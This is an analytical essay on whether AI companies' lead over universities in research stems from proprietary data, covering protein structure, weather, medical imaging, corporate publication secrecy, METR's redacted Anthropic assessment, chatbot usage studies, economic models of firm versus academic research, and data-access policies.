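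Waymo argues that cameras need the support of other sensors. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Fred Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also calls the idea of gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless car a "false summit". Waymo is not a neutral judge of its competitor's strategy, but its lead suggests that sensors and engineering matter as well as the amount of data. Neither company's lead over universities comes from data alone, because a university would also struggle to pay for a fleet of cars, remote operators and years of safety testing.

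### Medical imaging

In medical imaging, hospitals and universities have the data that technology companies want. Heller and colleagues audited conference papers and found that more than half used only private data, mostly from medical institutions. Some hospitals and universities have released large collections, such as Stanford's CheXpert, which contains over 220,000 chest X-rays.

University researchers have produced some of the most widely used methods in biomedical image analysis. In 2015 a group at the University of Freiburg introduced U-Net, a neural network that outlines structures such as cells or tumours in an image. For one test, the group had only 30 labelled microscope images, so it made more training examples by stretching and bending them. Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center later developed nnU-Net, which automatically adjusts the network and its training to suit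 a new data set.

In medical imaging, the institutions with the data did much of the leading research, which is consistent with the prediction that private data gives its holders an advantage. But low compute requirements may explain this equally well, because researchers could train the original U-Net on a single graphics processor. Medical researchers' knowledge of which findings matter to doctors may also have helped. And U-Net succeeded partly because it needed few images, so its success is poor evidence that fundamental work requires a large private collection.

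A company with money and engineers can still do strong medical research without owning the data, as long as a hospital agrees to share it. In 2016 Google researchers published a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, trained on about 128,000 retinal photographs from an American screening programme and hospitals in India.

A hospital or university with good records may also lack the resources to use them. Klosowski (2026) argues in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that some university teams are capable of leading medical AI research but do not have enough computing power. Klosowski founded an initiative to help institutions share such resources, and so has an interest in the argument. Each hospital also has data only on its own patients, so it may have too few cases of a rare disease to train a model, even though hospitals as a group have plenty.

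### How well the prediction does

The table summarises who led in each field and whether that agrees with the prediction.

| Field | Who has the important data | Who made the main advances | Agrees with the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Everyone, except for drug companies' private structures | Google DeepMind, with universities close behind | No, though the lead was short |
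| Weather | Everyone | Google DeepMind and Huawei, then universities and public forecasters | Partly |
| Mathematics | Everyone | OpenAI, building on university mathematics | No |
| Recommender systems | Companies | Universities and companies for methods, companies at full scale | Partly |
| Robotics and driving | Companies, which bought much of the robot data | Universities at first, then mostly companies | Yes, but money could explain it too |
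| Medical imaging | Hospitals and universities | Mostly universities and research hospitals | Yes, but experiments are also cheaper |

Protein structure and mathematics are the clearest evidence against data ownership as the main explanation for companies' advances. In both fields, a company made a major advance even though universities had at least as much relevant data and far more specialists. Weather forecasting is also evidence against it, because the public institution that created the data did not build the first leading models. Companies evidently have other advantages that can be enough without proprietary data, such as large teams that concentrate on one problem.

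Autonomous driving supports the argument most strongly. The useful data come from running a fleet, no one without a fleet has anything comparable, and universities have fallen far behind in a field they once led. Recommender systems support it less strongly, because although company logs are clearly valuable, several standard methods came from universities. Data also matter a great deal in robotics, but companies mostly buy them, so the field fits an explanation based on budgets better than one based on data collected from customers.

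How long each lead lasted fits the argument better than who was first. A competitor that understands a new method can train its own version if the data are public, as Baker's group and ECMWF did, but may not be able to if the data are private. Data ownership might therefore explain little about why a company makes a discovery but quite a lot about why others cannot soon match its system. There are too few cases to be confident of this, and how quickly others catch up also depends on how much the company publishes.

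This comparison covers only six hand-picked fields, so it is not conclusive. AlphaFold and the local smoothing proof are natural examples because they were famous company successes, and less famous university successes with public data are easy to overlook. Deciding which results count as main advances also requires judgement. Someone who valued new methods over working products would give universities more credit in recommender systems and robotics.

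The fields also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of private data. Companies keep data private where they expect to make money from them, and they spend more on researchers and compute there. Even if all six fields had fit the prediction, this higher spending would have explained the companies' lead equally well. A better test would use many randomly chosen fields, measure the budgets and compute in each, and check whether private data still predicted the size of the companies' lead after accounting for both.

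Researchers could also follow a single field as its data become more or less exclusive. Research on how drugs bind to proteins is a good candidate, because drug companies are now training models on their private structures while OpenBind is adding to the public ones. If the companies' models perform better mainly on the kinds of molecules that only the companies have studied, and the gap closes when similar structures become public, private data will be a much more convincing explanation for their lead than larger budgets.

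## What companies publish and what they keep secret

How long a company's lead lasts depends partly on what it tells its competitors. If exclusive data protect its profits, as Hartmann and Henkel argued, a company can publish its methods and keep only the data secret. Large technology firms mostly did this until about 2022. Since then they have become much more secretive about their methods, although their private data have continued to grow.

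### The open years

During the 2010s, companies that were secretive about most of their work published a great deal about AI. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, made open research a condition of starting Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013. Apple did not let its AI researchers publish until December 2016, when secrecy was making it hard to hire them.

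Apple already had data from hundreds of millions of customers, so by Hartmann and Henkel's reasoning it could have safely published research years earlier, but it started only when it needed to recruit.

Companies had other reasons to be open besides recruitment. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Students who learned these tools at university could start work at Google or Facebook with little training, and outside programmers improved the software for free. Publishing also brought prestige, as when DeepMind described in *Nature* how its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player.

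OpenAI was able to build on the most important idea Google published in this period without Google's data. *Attention Is All You Need*, written by eight Google researchers in 2017, described the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. Google used transformers to improve its search engine, where its click records, which nobody else could match, were a complementary asset. But the design worked just as well on text that anyone could collect. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a collection of unpublished books and later ones mostly on web pages. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which Google soon treated as a threat to its search business.

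### The retreat since 2022

OpenAI had begun to withhold some of its work before ChatGPT. In 2019 it delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters and the mixture of training data. But its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data, compute and training method, with OpenAI citing both competition and safety.

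Google began restricting publication of its AI research at about the same time. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Semafor describes the same change across the top AI firms, which asked employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

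A six-month publication delay can extend a company's lead from four months to ten if competitors need four months to put a published method to use and don't discover it themselves. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so some methods may be out of date by the time outsiders can read about them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above 37 in 2023. The index's team rewrote its questions for 2025, so harder questions may explain part of the fall. The team invited 23 companies to take part, but only seven wrote their own reports. The team wrote the reports for the other six companies it scored, and those companies may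 have scored lower because nobody inside them filled in the gaps.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and what happens once people use their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry withholding key information. Hartmann and Henkel would expect secrecy about data. Their argument has more difficulty explaining secrecy about compute, because a competitor cannot copy a data set by learning how many chips a company used.

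IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also did well. All three sell mainly to other businesses, and none has a consumer service on the scale of Google's or Meta's. If private data made companies more willing to be open, the companies with the most data should have scored best. But the comparison is not quite fair, because companies lose points for keeping their training data secret, and that secrecy is supposed to make it safe for them to publish their methods. Business customers may also demand more information from their suppliers.

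Many AI start-ups publish no research. A 2026 preprint on highly valued AI start-ups found that more than half had no qualifying paper, and that the top 5 percent of firms drew over 90 percent of the citations. A firm without papers might be keeping its research secret, or it might be selling products built on other people's research. The lack of publishing fits Hartmann and Henkel's argument, since few start-ups own large exclusive data sets, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most start-ups cannot afford fundamental research.

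### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The most explicit case of a company hiding research information came in November 2026. METR, the evaluator that analysed OpenAI's loss record, had examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

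METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the published report, and allowed METR to tell readers that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not clearly describe some of the missing material without revealing it.

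A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the full version. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing pages describe training methods, experimental results or the choice of training data. But Anthropic evidently believed that the pages would help competitors who had never seen its customers' conversations, which suggests that it did not consider exclusive data enough to protect its position.

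The redactions also make the result harder to judge. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which other researchers cannot weigh for themselves.

Private access, including to an unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report, allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

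Google, however, is a better test of Hartmann and Henkel's argument than Anthropic. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has no search engine or social network, so much of its value probably lies in its methods, which it therefore has every reason to hide. Google has some of the world's largest private data sets and had published freely for years, but it still became more secretive.

### Why a company with private data might still hide its methods

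A company's proprietary data may protect it from universities and small firms, but not from competitors with equally good data. Suppose that publishing a method is worth 30 million dollars to a company in recruitment and outside improvements, and that each competitor able to use the method reduces the company's profit by 20 million. The company gains 10 million by publishing if it has one such competitor, but loses 10 million if it has two. In the second case, it would keep the method secret even if a hundred universities lacked the data to use it.

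This would explain why Google became more careful once OpenAI had a popular chatbot and was collecting conversations of its own. Part of the argument would still hold, since data could make company research more productive than university research even if they no longer make it safe to publish. But Hartmann and Henkel used data to explain both why companies do fundamental research and why they publish it, and the second explanation now works only where a company has few serious competitors.

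When Meta released the weights of a large Llama model in 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that the company did not make its living by selling access to models. It earned its money from advertising on services that nobody could copy by downloading Llama, which protected its business even when it gave a model away. A year later Meta still had its users and their data, but Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released, and gave safety as the reason.

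Safety is a real reason for some secrecy. A method that makes a model better at designing dangerous viruses or breaking into computers could do harm if misused, whoever owns the training data. But safety motives are hard to separate from commercial ones, because both usually lead a company to withhold the same things. Anthropic's wish not to accelerate other developers could come from fear of losing its lead or from fear that AI is advancing too quickly. The second motive is believable because its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, but White mentions commercial sensitivity first.

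Companies have not stopped publishing. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in *Nature* in 2025 how it had trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. It released the model's weights but not its training data. Hartmann and Henkel predicted this pattern, but DeepSeek's app became widely popular only after R1's release, so exclusive customer data can hardly explain why the company felt safe releasing the model.

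How a company ranks against its competitors may be a better guide to what it publishes. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A company just behind the leaders has less to lose by giving its work away, and it gains attention and outside help. The leaders also publish, but they share results more often than methods. For example, OpenAI released its complete proof of the local smoothing conjecture but not the method for training the models that found it.

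DeepMind became less willing to publish AlphaFold's code once there was a business to protect. It published AlphaFold 2 in 2021 together with its code, even though it had no private data to prevent others from copying the system. When it published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it described the method but withheld the code, then released it for academic use six months later after many scientists had protested. Both systems relied mainly on the same public archive of protein structures, but by the time of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the technology to design drugs.

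### Studies of how people use AI

To find out what hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot, a researcher needs the chatbot's logs. Public collections such as WildChat are only a partial substitute, so the company that owns the logs has an advantage in this kind of research that more funding for other researchers can barely reduce.

In 2025, OpenAI released a large study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and universities including Harvard. It examined about 1.1 million sampled conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The team also obtained employment data for about 130,000 users, but could see only averages for groups of at least 100 people.

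Anthropic published its first Economic Index study the same year. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched about four million conversations with Claude to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They used a system called Clio, in which a model summarises each conversation and groups similar ones. To protect people's privacy, Clio discards groups that are too small.

| | OpenAI's study | Anthropic's study |
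|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 1.1 million | About 4 million |
| Sorted by | Topic, purpose and whether the message was for work | Work task, and whether the model did the task or helped a person do it |
| Example of a finding | 73% of messages in June 2025 were not about work, up from 53% a year earlier | 37% of conversations concerned computing and mathematical work |
| Programming | 4% of messages | The largest group of tasks |
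| What outsiders received | The instructions for sorting messages, and overall results | Tables of results for each task |

Anthropic and OpenAI report different patterns of chatbot use mainly because they have different customers. Programming accounts for a large share of use in Anthropic's data but only a small share in OpenAI's, so neither company can describe the use of AI in general from its own logs. OpenAI's figures also leave out business accounts, minors, and people who had refused to let the company train on their messages.

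Outsiders can check some of this work, but not the labels on the conversations behind the published figures. They can use Anthropic's tables to recalculate its averages or compare the tasks with wages, and they can run OpenAI's sorting instructions on WildChat, as OpenAI's own team did when it compared the model's labels with people's judgements.

Small errors in those labels can matter a lot for rare kinds of use. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are about a mental-health crisis. If the model recognises all of them but also mislabels 2 percent of the others, the published share will be about 4 percent, twice the true figure. A researcher could find and correct this error by reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations in the logs, but could not detect it from the published table alone.

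### When a company controls the evidence about its own product

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies' control over data about their products is unusual in science. Oil companies did their own research on climate change, but independent scientists could measure the atmosphere too. A technology company generates the data about its product's effects, decides who sees the data, and may face regulation because of what the data show. Its scientists usually need permission to publish.

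Most of the evidence in the article concerns social media, where the problem is older. Facebook employees published a study reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the company acted during a peak in hate speech, which might have fallen anyway. They also know of no study the company has published about a measure that failed. If a company tries 20 useless measures and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. Readers who see only the apparent success cannot account for the other 19 attempts.

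A company can also influence a result through choices that seem technical. In one study, Meta's researchers accepted a 10 percent chance of a false positive when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election that Meta conducted with academics, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. That result passed the usual 5 percent test (*p* = 0.015) but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes (*p* = 0.076). The correction was good practice, but the objection is that the test for benefits was easier than the test for possible harm.

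Meta kept control over research even when it worked with independent academics. It had to approve every experiment in the election project, and the project's official observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. In an earlier programme, Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data, then learned after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that this was deliberate. But the researchers had no other data to check it against.

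These examples do not prove that AI companies have distorted their usage studies, and a company that wanted to hide everything would be unlikely to publish millions of categorized conversations. But *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that staff had left its economics team partly for that reason. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's work.

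*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that at six American universities. It drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 on generative AI. The companies concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Much less of their research dealt with what happens when people use the models in medicine or finance, or with features that might persuade or addict users.

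Companies have the best data on those later problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities, so their choice of topics probably influences what others study. But Strauss and colleagues could count only published papers, and they found those on risky uses by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The companies do revise their models in response to users' experience, so they may study these problems without publishing the results, in which case only public knowledge is lacking.

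Buying more computers would not help universities with any of this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want collaboration with companies to continue, because it gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain. But they want journals to require independent ethical review of company experiments on people, as journals already do for university experiments, and to enforce the disclosure of funding and special access. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded, but a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest registering studies in advance, which would give outsiders some idea of how many a company starts and never publishes. Registration is less reliable when the company already holds the data, because it can check the result before deciding whether to register the study.

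## How research divides between firms and universities, and what wider access would change

Arrow and Nelson wanted universities to do basic research because firms could not capture enough of the profit from it. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) gave a different reason, which would hold even if a firm could own every discovery it paid for. Scientists value the freedom to choose their own problems and accept lower pay at a university to keep it, but the university cannot make them work on whatever is most useful. A firm can direct their work, but it has to pay them more to make up for the freedom they lose.

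### Cheap freedom and expensive direction

Suppose a product worth *V* needs one more successful piece of research. A scientist who takes the practical approach succeeds with probability *p*. Left alone, the scientist prefers that approach with probability *a*, and otherwise works on something that brings the product no closer. The expected value of the research is then *apV* at a university and *pV* at a firm, but the firm pays a higher wage. If the extra pay is *g*, the university is the better place when

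*g* > (1 − *a*)*pV*

For example, suppose *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.6, *V* is $10 million, and a firm's team costs $3 million more than a university's. The research has an expected value of $5 million at the firm and $3 million at the university. Choosing the university loses $2 million in expected value but saves $3 million in pay, so the university should do the work.

Aghion and colleagues also explain the extra pay, *g*, that scientists ask of firms. Suppose scientists dislike having to follow an approach they did not want as much as losing *z* in pay. They expect this to happen at a firm with probability 1 − *a*, so they ask for (1 − *a*)*z* on top of the academic wage. Substituting this for *g* reduces the condition to *z* > *pV*. The value of *a* drops out because scientists who seldom prefer the practical approach are both less useful to a university and more expensive for a firm. In the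 example, *z* is 7.5 million dollars and *pV* is 5 million, so the condition holds.

Most research is several steps from a product, and each step has to succeed before the next can begin. The table extends the example to a product worth $100 million, where a team costs $1 million per step at a university and $4 million at a firm. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Steps left, including this one | Value of succeeding at this step | Expected gain at a firm | Expected gain at a university |
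|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 46 | 29 |
| 2 | 46 | 19 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 19 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −1.25 | 0.65 |

Success at one step is worth as much as the next step is worth to whichever organisation is better placed to do it. Four steps from the product, success is worth so little that a firm would lose money on the research, but a university team costs less and is still worth funding. Aghion and colleagues prove that a project should never return from a firm to a university, even if the chance of success varies from step to step. In their model, research is basic if it is many steps from a product, whether or not anyone can own the result.

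A project can also move to a firm too soon. In one of their examples, a project with eight steps has a 7.8 percent chance of ending in a product under the best policy, which keeps the first three steps at universities. If a firm instead takes over after the first step, as soon as it could make any profit, the chance falls to 4.4 percent. Because the firm pays high wages, it hires only about two scientists for the next step, far fewer than a university would.

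Firms also neglect side branches of research. Suppose a discovery leads to an applied project two steps from the market and a more basic one five steps away. The basic project may be more valuable at academic wages but lose money at a firm's higher wages, so the firm assigns all its scientists to the applied one. At a university, scientists following their own interests would make some progress on both.

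### What private data would change

The model does not include data as a factor, so the following extension is only an illustration. Suppose private data raise a firm's chance of success by half, from 0.5 to 0.75. In the one-step example, the research is then worth 7.5 million dollars at the firm, or 4.5 million after subtracting the extra pay, compared with 3 million at the university, so the firm should do the work. If the university had the same data, its research would also be worth 4.5 million dollars, the same as the firm's after the extra pay.

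In the longer example, a firm with the data would take on the last six steps instead of the last three. Data would therefore lead it to do more basic research, as Hartmann and Henkel argued. If the university had the same data, the firm would still be the better place for those six steps, though by a smaller margin. This is because a higher chance of success in later steps makes every earlier step more valuable, and firms have the advantage when the value is high. The firm takes on more steps mainly because data makes research more productive, and much less because the data is exclusive, so more compute would have the same effect.

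In this model, firms might do basic AI research without any advantage in data. If a company can put a general method into its search engine within months, even a fundamental result is only a step or two from a product.

The assumptions about pay and control fit AI less well. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, in which jobs with more scientific freedom paid about 20 to 30 percent less. AI companies have often paid several times a university salary, but much of that gap reflects competition for a small number of people. During the 2010s, the best company laboratories also promised researchers a good deal of freedom.

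Aghion and colleagues allow for such laboratories in a version of their model where managers have to spend effort learning enough to direct their scientists. Managers have more reason to make that effort as the research gets closer to a product. This matches how AI companies tightened control over publication once chatbots became a business, though stronger competition would have had the same effect.

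### Who works on what

If firms have a comparative advantage in data-heavy research, they and universities should work on different problems, and to some extent they do. Liang and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of references was. The median university paper from 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper, and university papers still scored higher after adjustment for field, team size and seniority. Companies led in finished systems, with company teams proposing 25 of the leading models from 2022 in the sample and university teams proposing two.

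Papers written jointly by companies and universities were cited about as often as company papers but were less novel than university papers. The most novel joint papers had academics as both first and last authors, the positions usually held by those who lead the work.

Unusual references are an imperfect sign of a new idea. One highly unusual paper that Liang and colleagues mention combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to read chest X-rays. Part of the universities' lead in novelty may therefore come from applying AI to other sciences.

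Yue found the same difference in topics within the work of individual researchers. When people with both a university and a company job wrote with company colleagues, their papers were less likely to be about medicine (by 53 percent), biochemistry (74 percent) and physics (10 percent). The share of their papers on computer science rose by about 7 percentage points. The company may have steered them towards its own interests, or they may have kept their medical projects for university colleagues who already worked with a hospital.

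In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos sorted the AI papers in a large preprint archive by topic. Papers with a company author were more often about recommender systems, advertising, language, vision and running models efficiently on graphics processors. Papers without one were more often about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and methods outside deep learning.

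Access to data could explain some of this pattern. Companies have the click records needed for advertising research, and hospitals have medical scans. Access to compute could explain the work on graphics processors equally well. Neither explains the research on self-driving cars, in which universities specialised more than companies did, even though companies had far more driving data. Companies may have published little of their work on driving. Commercial interest could also explain most of the pattern, since a company that sells advertising would study it whoever owned the data.

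### An algorithm found at Anthropic

A mathematical result from October 2026 shows a different division of labour. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. After decades without a real improvement, researchers hypothesised that none was possible, and used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. It also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

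The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring any extra overhead. The result is important for understanding which problems are hard.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the difficulty of a related problem. Instead, it developed a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman, at Columbia, and Vassilevska Williams, at MIT, under a confidentiality agreement, and offered to pay them. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced part of the argument with known results, and worked out further consequences. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean.

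Academic researchers had laid much of the groundwork by proving, over years, that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give fast algorithms for others. They mostly used these proofs as evidence that the problems were hard, but the proofs also meant that one new algorithm led to many others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different mathematical identities, without success.

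Other academics soon went further. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), published on 17 November, gives a solution of about five pages that avoids the original's matrix methods and, unlike the original, also works for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. Fischer (2026), who works at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, disproved a related hypothesis in a long chat with an OpenAI model, then refined the result with an Anthropic one. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, which presents the result, Fischer describes the human input as minimal. Researchers outside the AI companies can therefore use the companies' models to make such discoveries as well as explain them.

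Private customer data played no obvious part in this work. The work also undermines the wage argument in Aghion and colleagues' model, because an AI model needs no extra pay to work on an assigned problem, and a university can assign it one as easily as a firm can. At an illustrative price of 50 dollars per million tokens, the 3SUM session would have cost 800 dollars, excluding failed attempts and the cost of developing the AI model. If AI models do more of the research, the difference between firms and universities will depend more on who can use the best models and which questions each chooses.

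### Efficient specialisation or a narrower field

One can see this division of work as efficient. Companies build large systems and run expensive experiments, while universities try unusual combinations, study medicine and ethics, and explain results from companies' models. Each does what it is relatively good at and uses the other's published work.

Companies may be pulling the whole field towards their own interests. Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI research grew after 2012 but, by most of their measures, stopped growing around 2017. Papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than equally large samples of other papers. The researchers also compared 188 organisations in 18 ways. Companies had a narrower range in 15 of these comparisons, but only five of those differences were clearly larger than chance would produce.

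MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with Google and Microsoft, were among the organisations with the narrowest range of research topics. These four universities also work with companies more than most universities do. If research were divided well between firms and universities, one might expect them to take up the topics that companies neglect, but smaller universities seem to have done more of that. The study does not establish that companies caused these universities to focus on fewer topics. A university with many deep-learning experts might have chosen the same topics anyway.

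A narrower field could miss the next important method. The training procedure behind deep learning existed for decades before computers were fast enough to make it very useful, and university researchers did a lot to keep work on it going. However, Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some variety may come from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. A field can improve by abandoning a poor method, even though this makes it narrower.

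The figures up to 2020 are better evidence of specialisation than of an overall loss of variety. They cannot rule out the neglect of side branches of basic research that Aghion and colleagues describe, because they count only published papers and so miss projects that were never started.

### Matching the remedy to the shortage

Governments and universities have tried several ways to help researchers outside companies. Most address one shortage and do little about the others.

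| What researchers lack | Remedy | Where it is in use | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | US National AI Research Resource | Pilot since 2024 | Companies' private records |
| Platform data for studying harm | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Large platforms and search engines in the EU | Data for other kinds of research |
| Shared training data | Publicly funded data sets | Biology, weather and many other fields | Records of how people use a product |
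| Confidential records | Secure data rooms | Government statistics, health | Enough compute for large models |
| Enough cases of a disease | Joint training by hospitals | Medical research projects | Records from outside medicine |
| Data, compute and engineers together | Joint appointments | Many AI companies | Help for people companies do not hire |

The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers computing time, data sets and models contributed by government agencies and companies. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, created an operations centre for it. The University of California, San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). Its job is to widen access to computing power and other resources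 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

In August, NSF had announced a separate 100-million-dollar programme of state and regional hubs. If all of that money went on chips at 2 dollars an hour, it would buy 50 million hours, enough for 1,250 runs of the largest DataComp experiment. Another 83 million dollars from NSF is for shared data infrastructure. These programmes could greatly help researchers who lack compute or well-organised scientific data, but they don't provide access to search engine logs.

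Article 40 of the Digital Services Act can require companies to give researchers access to data for certain purposes. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it for their project. If the regulator approves, the company must provide access, though it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025.

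The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, or ways to reduce them. A university could therefore use the law to study how a recommender system affects teenagers, but not to develop a better one. A related rule requires companies to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing this access.

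Secure data rooms let researchers analyse records without taking them away. The US Census Bureau runs more than 30 research data centres that hold confidential information on businesses and households. Researchers pass a background check and work on the bureau's systems, and staff review the results before release. England's OpenSAFELY platform also keeps researchers from seeing the records. They write their programs using dummy data, and the platform runs the programs on the health records of tens of millions of patients.

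A table of averages is fairly easy to review, but a trained model is much harder because it may have memorised individual records. Secure rooms therefore suit statistical studies better than AI training.

Hospitals can train a model together without sharing their patient records, using a method called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the adjusted parameters to a central computer. The computer averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result back for another round of training. If one hospital has 300 patients and another has 100, the first hospital's parameters get three quarters of the weight.

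In a 2022 study of brain tumours by Pati and colleagues, 71 institutions trained a model on scans from 6,314 patients. The model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons target 33 percent better than one trained on a small public collection. The method still leaves some privacy risk, because a model's parameters can reveal something about the records used to train it. Hospitals must also label their scans in the same way, which takes more effort than averaging the parameters.

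Joint appointments offer the most complete access, because a researcher who also works at a company can use its data, computers and engineers. But the company chooses whom to hire and usually decides what those researchers may publish. Yue's figures suggest that the company also influences which topics they study.

### What happened when data became open

After the American government handed sales of Landsat satellite images to a company in the 1980s, prices rose to as much as 4,400 dollars per image. They later fell, and the archive became free in 2008. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied about 24,000 publications that used the images. They found that cheaper access led to more and better research. Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most, and newcomers often studied neglected regions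 near their homes.

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) studies the gradual spread across the United States of the Census Bureau's research centres, which give researchers access to confidential data. When a centre opened nearby, economists who worked with data published more in leading journals, and government and policy documents cited them more often. Some of the benefit reached economists who did not use the confidential data. Controlled access can therefore help research a good deal, even when the records never become public.

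The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public genome project did, and restricted use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but work on those genes still lagged years later.

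Engineered laboratory mice are another test, because some experiments require the right mouse just as others require the right data. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues extended the earlier model to examine how researchers respond when such an input becomes more open. They expected companies to concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. Murray and colleagues, including several of the same economists, later found that easier access to the mice brought in new researchers and led to a wider range of follow-up studies.

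These cases make it likely that opening company data would help outside researchers. The size of the effect in AI is harder to guess, because a research group with a billion chatbot conversations might not have the chips to train on them, whereas an ecologist could study a Landsat image on an ordinary computer.

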